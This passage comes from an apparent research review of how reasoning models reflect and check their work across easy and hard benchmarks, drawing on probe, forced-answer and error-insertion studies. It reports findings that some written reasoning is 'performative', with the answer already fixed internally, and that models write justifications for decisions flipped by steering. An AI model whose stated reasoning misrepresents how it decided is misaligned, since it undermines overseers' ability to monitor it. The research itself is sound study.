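Suppose a question asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars. Without options, a model can write "about 95% carbon dioxide" and stop. If the options are nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and argon, it might write:

> Nitrogen? That's the main gas on Earth, but Mars has only a few per cent. Oxygen? No, there's just a trace. There isn't much argon either. That leaves carbon dioxide.

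The word list in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* would count "but" as a reflection, and Ren and colleagues' GPQA lists would count "rule out" twice. A judge using Kim and colleagues' definitions would probably find two question-and-answer pairs and several perspective shifts. But none of this is reflection, because the model never revisits an earlier conclusion.

Going through the options can also be a way to check an answer. A model that had already settled on carbon dioxide might consider the other gases to make sure that none fits better. In a calculation, the model can tell that it has made a mistake if its result isn't among the options. But it may take a match as confirmation and stop checking too early, since question writers often base wrong options on common mistakes.

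Models can find a lot to reason about in the answer options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed 12 models the options without the question. GPT-5 still answered 55.7% of questions correctly on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. In 180 traces from three of the models, they saw reasoning that recalled facts about individual options, rejected false statements, looked for the odd one out and guessed what the missing question was.

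Options also affect how models reason when they can see the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and free-answer versions of questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They calculated how much a model gained from the options beyond what random guessing would add:

gain = multiple-choice accuracy − [free-answer accuracy + (1 − free-answer accuracy) ÷ k]

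Here k is the number of options. If a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options, guessing on the rest would raise its score to 70%. A score of 80% with the options would be 10 percentage points above that. Large models that reasoned with the options scored significantly higher than when they answered without them. The advantage shrank when "none of the above" sometimes replaced the correct option, which makes elimination less reliable.

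Answer options can also make reasoning worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, and reasoning models became substantially more accurate. In the paper's example, the model jumps between the options looking for superficial support, but works through the story in order when they are removed. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested similar questions with seven options and found that the effect on accuracy depended on the model. In two open-weight models, correct answers to the more deeply nested questions relied more on the options, as they would if the models were eliminating wrong ones. If models generally turn to the options when they are unsure, harder multiple-choice questions could produce more apparent reflection even if the models don't check their earlier reasoning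 more often.

But answer options don't always produce signs of doubt. The shuffled-objects task averaged only 0.40 conflicts, though an example in the paper by Kim and colleagues has five options. The model can keep track of who holds which object and then pick the matching option. The MATH problems have no options, yet algebra and geometry averaged more than four conflicts. GPQA-Diamond had over 50% more conflicts than these two mathematics tasks but fewer questions and answers, although error rates were similar. Comparing the options could explain the extra conflicts, but so could differences between science and mathematics.

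Going through the answer options once would add only a few reflective expressions, compared with about 85 backtracking expressions in a typical GPQA-Diamond trace. The multiple-choice format probably matters most when traces are short, or when an uncertain model goes through the options repeatedly. To measure its effect, researchers could give a model the same questions with and without options and count the reflections. Raman and colleagues used both formats but compared accuracy, not reflection counts.

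### Recalling a fact and deriving a result

When a model derives an answer in several steps, it can check the result by repeating a step or using another method. If it can't recall a fact, it has nothing to recalculate. It can try again, look for related facts or compare the options, but these all rely on the same knowledge that was inadequate the first time. A trace could therefore express a lot of doubt without containing a check that is likely to find the error.

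Kim and colleagues print a trace for a chemistry question that describes a four-step synthesis and asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the product has. DeepSeek-R1 recalls a well-known reaction of a similar compound at least four times and repeatedly notes that the ring in the question isn't benzene. Gemini labelled several of these passages as conflicts or backtracking, although most of them add little new information. The model also has to work out the product's structure, so the trace involves more than recall. GPQA contains physics calculations too, so a high reflection count for the whole benchmark doesn't show which kind of question produced it.

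In Ren and colleagues' word counts at training step 80, wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond contained more backtracking than right ones (26.8 against 12.3 expressions per 1,000 tokens) and less self-verification (4.2 against 7.3). Wrong answers to programming problems showed the same pattern, and those problems probably depend less on obscure facts, so the counts don't point to a pattern specific to missing knowledge.

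A study of medical questions provides some indirect evidence. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older models that are not reasoning models. After each answer, a prompt told the model to review its reasoning as a critic. If it found no error, the process stopped. Otherwise it revised the answer and reviewed it again, for up to ten rounds. These are the accuracies before and after:

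| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exams) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

Most questions needed no more than one round. Both models averaged the most rounds on MedQA, and Zhan and colleagues suggest this is because its questions require several steps of clinical reasoning. Both averaged the fewest on PubMedQA, even though they were least accurate there. GPT-4o got 29% of the PubMedQA questions wrong at first but revised fewer than 15% of its answers, so it must have approved at least about half of its wrong answers at the first review.

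In this study, the amount of checking did not follow the error rate. The results fit the idea that a chain of reasoning gives models more to check than recall does, but they don't confirm it, because PubMedQA tests the interpretation of research abstracts rather than recall. A better test would compare recall questions with derivations that have the same format and pass rate, and count rechecks and rethinks separately.

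## Does the checking do more work on hard problems than on easy ones?

Written reasoning usually affects the answer more on hard problems than on easy ones. This is less certain for the checks within that reasoning, because most experiments test the whole trace without isolating the checks. Kang, Long and their colleagues found that most rechecks leave the result unchanged on both easy and hard sets, but that doesn't show whether the answer was already fixed before the model checked it.

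### How to test whether the reasoning matters

One method is to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from many traces to predict the answer each trace ends with, whether or not it is correct. They then apply the probe to the beginnings of new traces. If it can predict the final answer from the first tenth of a trace, the rest may not have affected it.

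In forced answering, which needs no classifier, researchers cut the trace short, add text that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer immediately. If this answer matches the model's original answer, the model could probably have stopped there. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the sudden interruption may make the answer worse.

Both methods show when an answer becomes available, but not whether the model uses what it has written. Error insertion tests this more directly by changing one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. In the counting problem from the first section, researchers could change the number of multiples of 6 from 16 to 19. If the model then answers 50 + 33 − 38 = 45, the error has carried through to the answer. If it answers 51 without mentioning the change, it has not used the written number. If it writes that the number should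 be 16, it has corrected the error.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect different results on different tasks. According to the paper, if a model can solve a task in a single pass (the computation that produces one token), erasing its written reasoning does not hurt its performance. If a task requires many steps in sequence, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. An obscure recall question could therefore be hard for people but require no written reasoning from a model that knows the fact.

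### When the answer becomes readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared MMLU-Redux with the harder GPQA-Diamond. They used two open-weight reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and tried to predict each model's final answer from successively longer parts of its trace. They did this in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for all the text so far and learnt which tokens to weight most. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time managed only 31.9%.
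- Forced answering made the model choose one of the four options at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. It named the option that the model seemed to be heading towards, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer internally but keeps writing as if still working it out. The monitor indicates what a careful reader could tell from the trace. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started at much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

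To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over the trace:

gap = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smoothed the accuracy curves and averaged the gap over sections that each covered 5% of the trace. As an invented example, suppose that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 95% over a whole trace, while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.25 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.45. These are the measured gaps, with the same calculation for forced answering:

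| Model | Probe, MMLU-Redux | Probe, GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer, MMLU-Redux | Forced answer, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1 and about half as large for gpt-oss-120b. A gap near zero means only that the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose at about the same rate, so a probe that stayed 20 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero.

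DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPQA-Diamond questions were partly predictable from the start of its reasoning. At that point, the probe, forced answering or both were right in about 60% of cases. With two independent random guesses among four options, at least one would be right only 44% of the time.

The probes may also have been worse at reading GPQA-Diamond traces, because Boppana and colleagues trained them only on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over all positions, they predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond and 50.7% of gpt-oss-120b's. Forced answering doesn't have this problem, yet it also gave a smaller gap on the harder set.

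The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU-Redux relies more on recall. Comparing models on the same MMLU-Redux questions avoids this problem. The probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the trace, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Averaged over the trace, probe accuracy was 55.4% for the smallest model, 64.5% to 73.4% for three medium-sized ones and 88.0% for the full model. This suggests that the reasoning matters more when the questions are harder for the model, although probes may simply work better on larger models.

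Even on GPQA-Diamond, much of the text wasn't needed to reach the answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Is a readable answer a decision?

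A probe may detect an option that the model is about to write rather than one it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right in only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

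The result was different on MMLU questions, where Qwen3-8B wrote a reasoning trace before answering. The final answer was easier for the probe to predict than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option by letter, the probe predicted the final answer 40 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common letter would. Upcoming words therefore probably don't explain the early predictions on MMLU-Redux. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

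Han and colleagues did not find early answers in the 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through its MMLU-Redux traces, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. But their probe used only 64 tokens at a time, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probe used the whole trace up to that point.

A probe can also predict an answer with high confidence before the model has settled on it. In one MMLU-Redux trace, DeepSeek-R1 was working out what a line of Python code would print, and the probe predicted an answer that fits Python 2 with about 90% confidence. At step 38 the model considered that the question was about Python 3, and both the trace and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

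### Reflections in confident and uncertain traces

If models reflected purely out of habit, reflections would be about equally common whether or not the model was confident. Boppana and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces. They called a trace confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout, as it did in 215 of the 522 traces. They then used Gemini to label steps in which the model backtracked, had a new insight or reconsidered its earlier reasoning.

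Confident traces had 0.020 reflections per step and the others had 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Both models reflected about twice as often per step when the probe was less certain. This comparison uses a single benchmark and adjusts for length, so it is better evidence that reflection increases with uncertainty than raw counts on easy and hard sets would be.

The rates are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which says reflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 reflections per step implies that confident traces contained roughly 28% of all steps and 15% of all reflections. Gemini was also told to flag only genuine changes of course, so these rates probably leave out most confirmatory rechecks, which may be more common in confident traces.

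The direction of the effect is also unclear. Uncertainty may lead to reflection, but reflection may also lower the probe's confidence and move the trace out of the confident group. To find out which came first, Boppana and colleagues looked for reflections within ten steps of changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top prediction.

The results were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as at other times, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. gpt-oss-120b reconsidered after 59% of shifts on MMLU-Redux, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond it reconsidered less often after shifts than after stretches without one. There were also signs that this model's reflections came before the shifts. Changing the size of the shift or the number of steps altered the results considerably, so the experiment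 doesn't show whether reflections change the answer or follow a change that has already happened.

### What happens after an inserted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of three models. Their main results come from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an older, non-reasoning model that writes out its steps when asked. They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and let the model continue from there.

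On GSM8K, they altered a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BigBench Hard, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. Another language model helped to classify the 21,238 continuations:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
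| BigBench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors inserted into the model's written reasoning led to wrong answers more often on datasets where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model, and that the answer depends more on it as tasks become harder.

Error spread is the most reliable column because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. The split between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Among the 15,336 continuations in which the error did not spread, the share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt. When two people labelled 500 continuations, they reclassified 86 of 119 supposed self-corrections as bypasses, because the model had never engaged with the error. The table therefore can't show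 whether self-correction becomes more common with difficulty.

The human labels also lowered the measured error spread on BigBench Hard, from 44% to 24% in a random sample, mostly because automatic scoring had marked correct answers as wrong. The order of the datasets stayed the same, with BigBench Hard highest, followed by MMLU at 15% and GSM8K at 0%.

GSM8K was the easiest dataset and also the only one with altered numbers, so Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. These are the rates of error spread on GSM8K and on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BigBench Hard:

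| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more often on the harder task, but their rates there still differed by 46 percentage points. On two other BigBench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, altered numbers led to wrong answers only 16.2% and 18.9% of the time.

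A regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This figure probably overstates how cleanly the experiment separates the two. The regression treated multi-step arithmetic as the highest level of difficulty, and the only errors at that level were altered numbers, so it counted the high rate at which those errors spread as an effect of difficulty. "Difficulty" here also means which dataset or task a question came from, so it includes any other differences between those datasets and tasks. Still, difficulty accounted for at least 96.7% when Jia and Mu grouped the tasks differently or entered the factors in another order.

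The differences between MMLU subjects are better evidence, because all the subjects had the same question format and the same kinds of inserted error. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations in high-school psychology, where Gemma's original accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%. The highest rate, 53.7%, was in global facts, which had only 54 continuations.

Global facts mainly tests recall, so a high rate of error spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed a long calculation. The model may just be easier to mislead when it doesn't know the answer. In either case, more error spread means that the written reasoning has more influence and that the model catches fewer of the errors in it. The results support the claim that written reasoning matters more on hard tasks, but not that checking works better there.

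The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with error spread of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BigBench Hard. The only reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter imitation of DeepSeek-R1, had much lower rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to stronger self-verification. However, they inserted the errors into the explanation the model writes after its reasoning trace. The model presumably still had the original trace to rely on, so the experiment doesn't test how errors spread within a reasoning trace.

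### How much individual checks change

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, tested what single reflections achieve by cutting successful AIME 2025 traces wherever the model wrote "Wait". At each cut, they told the model to finish with a final answer and sampled 100 completions. The share of correct answers estimates the chance of success at that point. They used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

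Most changes between one "Wait" and the next were small. Some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it greatly. Wolf and colleagues measured each change on a logarithmic scale:

change = log[(p after + 0.01) ÷ (p before + 0.01)]

Here p is the percentage of correct answers. This scale heavily weights improvements from near zero. A rise from 0% to 5% counts as 1.79, more than a rise from 20% to 80%, which counts as 1.35. Some of the large gains may therefore be only a few percentage points.

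The text between two cuts also contains ordinary work, so reflection may not account for the whole gain. And because these traces all ended in a correct answer, gains had to outweigh losses overall. In unsuccessful traces, which the researchers cut about every 1,000 tokens, the chance of success fluctuated but stayed low. With the usual random sampling, the smaller model kept returning to lines of reasoning it had already rejected in 48% of its failed traces, and the larger model did so in 38%.

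The paper also explains why a few good checks could matter more on longer problems. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh attempt would succeed only 0.12% of the time, so the model would need about 800 attempts on average. If it could always find its first wrong step and retry from there, it would need only seven or eight corrections. For a ten-step solution, the figures are about nine attempts and two or three corrections. This simplifies the proof by Wolf and colleagues, which also requires the model to find early errors. If checks find errors only in the second half of a solution, they offer little advantage over starting again.

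Many steps have little measurable effect even on competition problems. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, forced an answer immediately afterward and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects:

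score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% in the first case and from 40% to 10% in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.16. In the 7-billion-parameter imitation of DeepSeek-R1, the average score on AIME problems was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Newer models also write many steps with almost no effect. On MATH, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less.

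Some of these low-scoring steps were checks. In one test, Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it. By changing the model's activations to make it use the check, they corrected up to about 51% of the cases where it had ignored the check. A correct check may therefore have no effect even when following it would fix the answer. The test is artificial, though. The check is the only passage that disagrees with many altered numbers, so the model may have little reason to rely on it.

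Blocking reflections on easy and hard problems would be a more direct comparison. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, did something close to this by preventing five models from writing "wait" unless they gave it a high probability. They had found that models tend to be less certain about starting a reflection when it only affirms earlier work. These are the accuracies before and after they blocked every "wait" with a probability below 90%:

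| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 82.7% → 81.6% | 31.7% → 28.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% → 92.2% | 92.6% → 93.6% | 50.8% → 47.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93.6% → 94.2% | 93.8% → 93.8% | 70.4% → 66.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5% → 96.4% | 95.4% → 94.4% | 78.3% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% → 96.1% | 96.4% → 95.6% | 80.4% → 78.8% |

On average, blocking reflections didn't change accuracy on GSM8K, but lowered it by 0.4 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on AIME. Accuracy on AIME fell for all five models, which suggests that some of the blocked reflections were useful there. Traces became 8–17% shorter on AIME and 6–24% shorter on MATH500, so the larger accuracy loss on AIME doesn't seem to come from cutting a larger share of the text.

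The evidence is still weak. Each AIME score comes from only 30 problems with eight responses per problem, so a loss of 1.6 points is about four responses. With a threshold of 70%, the average loss was 0.7 points on both AIME and MATH500. Also, the models could still reflect using other words.

### What a reader can infer from a trace

On an easy task, a long trace is poor evidence that the model was undecided. One MMLU-Redux question asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began and throughout it. The comparison of options therefore probably had little effect on the choice, even though it reads like careful deliberation.

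A mistake in an easy trace is also weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. Gemma bypassed or corrected about 96% of the errors inserted into its GSM8K solutions, so a monitor that flagged every wrong step would raise many false alarms. On hard tasks, a wrong step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer, so a monitor is more useful, but it has to act before the model builds on the mistake.

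A reflection such as "wait, let me reconsider" is modest evidence that a model is uncertain. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, about 72% of all steps, and about 85% of steps containing a reflection, came from traces in which the probe was not confident throughout. On hard problems, the model is more likely to be truly uncertain, but many checks still change nothing.

The reasons given in a trace can also come after the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the model's activations to push it towards the opposite choice, the decision flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace then often contained a justification for the new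 decision.

To test whether a check affected the answer, a researcher can cut the trace just before and just after it, let the model continue many times from each point, and compare the answers. This requires the full trace and the ability to restart the model partway through it, so outsiders can generally do it only with open-weight models.

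## What else differs between an easy benchmark and a hard one?

Models usually produce longer traces and more wrong attempts on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. The hard benchmark's problems are also usually less familiar to the model, and there are often far fewer of them. Any of these differences can change how much reflection a researcher counts, even if difficulty does not affect how readily a model checks its work. The benchmarks may also differ in subject, format (such as multiple choice) and the token limit researchers set.

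### Trace length

A model that checks its work at a constant rate per step makes more checks in a longer trace, and traces can be longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Chen and colleagues ran two models on the same mathematics datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 139 steps per trace and the newer MiniMax-M2 averaged 431. If both models checked at the same rate, MiniMax-M2 would make about three times as many checks.

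Correcting for length also leaves out the extra checks that a hard problem needs because its solution is longer, so total counts are still useful for estimating the cost of running a model.

### Familiarity from training

A model's training data may include the problems of an older benchmark, or thousands like them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with GSM8K. A model trained on three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one trained on 10,000 can complete the next by following a learned pattern.

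There is good evidence that the easier mathematics benchmarks have leaked into training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score, meant to detect memorised text, for four small open-weight models. On MATH, the score ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for the reference model Pythia-1.4B. On a version of GSM8K with slightly altered text, the score was 0.0% for every model.

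A model that has memorized an answer may still write out a full solution, so the trace doesn't show whether it memorized the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes testing whether the model can still answer correctly without any working. A correct answer could also mean that the problem is easy enough for the model to solve without writing out steps.

To see how familiarity affects trace length, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a model from scratch only on finding paths through 30 × 30 grid mazes. For each maze, they recorded every operation the search algorithm A* performed to find the shortest route. The model learnt to write this record before giving the route. The number of operations A* needed was an exact measure of each maze's difficulty.

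The training set contained 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. A model with about 380 million parameters trained on the set roughly four times. It gave a correct route for 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and the length of its traces visibly followed the length of the true A* records. That relation disappeared on mazes generated by a different method, in the style of an earlier project, Searchformer.

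The model did worst on 100 grids with no obstacles, where it produced only 5 valid routes and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. An empty grid is trivial for a person but looks nothing like a Wilson maze, which has exactly one route between any two cells. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how much a problem differs from the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

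That conclusion only partly applies to large reasoning models. The maze model learnt to imitate one algorithm, A*, on one type of maze, whereas large models train on many kinds of problems and then receive rewards for correct answers. The maze model also failed on 95% of the empty grids, so its long traces there show what a model does when it can't solve the problem. And A* has no step for checking its own results, so the experiment is evidence about reasoning length but not about reflection.

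Evidence from larger models suggests that reasoning length is linked to difficulty itself, at least in part. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analysed H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that people had also attempted. In five open-weight reasoning models, traces tended to be longer on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, the correlation was −0.05. The correlations are weak, and people are presumably slower on unfamiliar puzzles too, so these results don't rule out familiarity as the explanation. Familiarity is a less plausible explanation for the steady growth in GPT-5.2's reasoning as Tomlinson and colleagues enlarged its inputs.

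Familiarity probably shortens traces without fully determining their length. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021 and have had years to spread across the web, while AIME 2025 was new when many of the models in these studies appeared. This difference in familiarity probably exaggerates the increase in trace length, and therefore in reflection counts, from the easy sets to the hard ones.

### The mix of right and wrong attempts

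A hard benchmark produces more wrong attempts, and wrong attempts tend to contain more reflection than right ones. Length explains only part of that difference. Wang compared H-ARC traces while holding the puzzle, the model and the trace length constant, and found 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in right ones.

For a strong model, the changing mix of right and wrong attempts may matter little. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.3% of the MATH problems used by Chen and colleagues, 87.0% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and 6 of 16 from AIME 2025. If every right attempt contained 188 backtracking expressions and every wrong one 323, the averages Hassid and colleagues found for a later version of the model, the mix alone would raise the average number of expressions by about 7% from MATH to the older AIME problems and by 41% from MATH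 to AIME 2025. The number of steps per trace doubled in the first comparison and nearly quadrupled in the second. The effect of the mix would be larger for a weaker model that goes from mostly right to almost always wrong.

The mix can also make reflection look harmful. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. They pooled 1,560 problems: 675 from OlympiadBench, 500 from MATH500, 272 from the science and mathematics set Minerva, 83 from AMC and 30 from AIME 2024. They detected reflection with a word list similar to that of Liu and colleagues, which leaves out "wait". The last column below is a calculation from their accuracies:

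| Model | Accuracy with reflection | Accuracy without | Responses with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.5% | 29.4% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-SimpleRL | 25.7% | 47.9% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | 16.0% | 54.0% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | 12.5% | 58.2% | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 14.4% | 1,080 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.2% | 22.8% | 1,055 |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups, so it reveals how large each group is. For Oat-Zero, overall accuracy was 53.40%, which gives:

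share with reflection = (54.01 − 53.40) ÷ (54.01 − 16.00) = 1.6%

That is 25 responses, of which 4 were right.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first four models, and two smaller ones like them, that spontaneous reflection is often ineffective and may cause errors. But these models rarely reflected, and the comparison doesn't account for which questions led them to do so. Oat-Zero solved 79.8% of MATH500 and 30.9% of Minerva. If its 25 reflective responses had all been to questions as hard as the average Minerva question, and reflection did no harm, about 8 would have been correct. Only 4 were, but this could be due to chance or to the questions being harder than that average.

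Reflection could even help on every kind of question and still look harmful in the pooled data. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, and reflects mostly on the hard ones:

| Questions | Right without reflection | Right with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard | 10 of 100 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Pooled | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |

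Responses with reflection are more accurate than those without it on both easy and hard questions. When all questions are pooled, however, their accuracy is two-thirds lower, because 90% of the responses with reflection are to hard questions and 90% of those without it are to easy ones. Giving easy and hard questions equal weight corrects for this, and accuracy is then 57.5% with reflection and 50% without it.

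A trend across groups can disappear or reverse within each group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports an example in data on reasoning traces. It examines whether models depend more on their written reasoning when they are less confident of the answer. The correlation between confidence and dependence was −0.97 across the averages for different languages, but −0.01 among the questions within each language.

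Jia and Mu found another case in their experiment with inserted errors. Overall, early errors spread to the answer more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%). Among errors with three or four steps left, however, late ones spread slightly more often (30.6% against 29.4%). A late error with so few steps left usually belongs to a short solution, and short solutions in this experiment came disproportionately from BigBench Hard, the hardest of the three datasets.

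In the two R1-Distill models, responses with reflection were much more accurate than those without it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the high-quality traces used to train these models. A token limit might also explain the difference. Expressions like "double-check" often come after a first answer, so a response that runs out of tokens before answering will be wrong and may contain none of them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 74.2% of MATH500 in this study, compared with more than 92% in others, so many of its responses may have been cut off or got stuck in loops.

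Zhang and colleagues also made the models reflect by adding a prompt such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here" after every wrong answer, so the models didn't choose when to reflect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B corrected 8% to 11% of its 852 wrong answers, and most other models corrected fewer than 5% of theirs. Difficulty also partly explains these low rates, because the test included only questions that the model had just failed.

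### Token limits and subject matter

A token limit can change a comparison between two benchmarks even when it is the same for both. In the figures from Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first answer on AIME 2025 and 3,705 after it. A limit of 14,000 tokens would leave only 1,746 tokens after the first answer in such a trace, less than half the original number. The average MATH500 trace, at 4,867 tokens, would be unaffected. A researcher would then see less checking on the harder benchmark only because the limit had removed it.

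Unequal limits, like those in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, can produce the opposite error by letting loops run longer on the hard set. Discarding unfinished responses doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the longest attempts, most of which are at hard questions.

Subject matter can also affect what a model writes when it gets a problem wrong. On H-ARC, Wang found more hedging in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. On a set of questions about logical relations, the rate of repeated five-word sequences was instead 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in right ones. A search for reflective words could therefore link reflection to failure in one subject and miss the repetition that accompanies failure in another.

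### Thirty problems

An average reflection count from AIME's 30 problems a year is imprecise, and sampling more attempts at each problem helps less than one might expect. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is approximately:

standard error = √[B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)]

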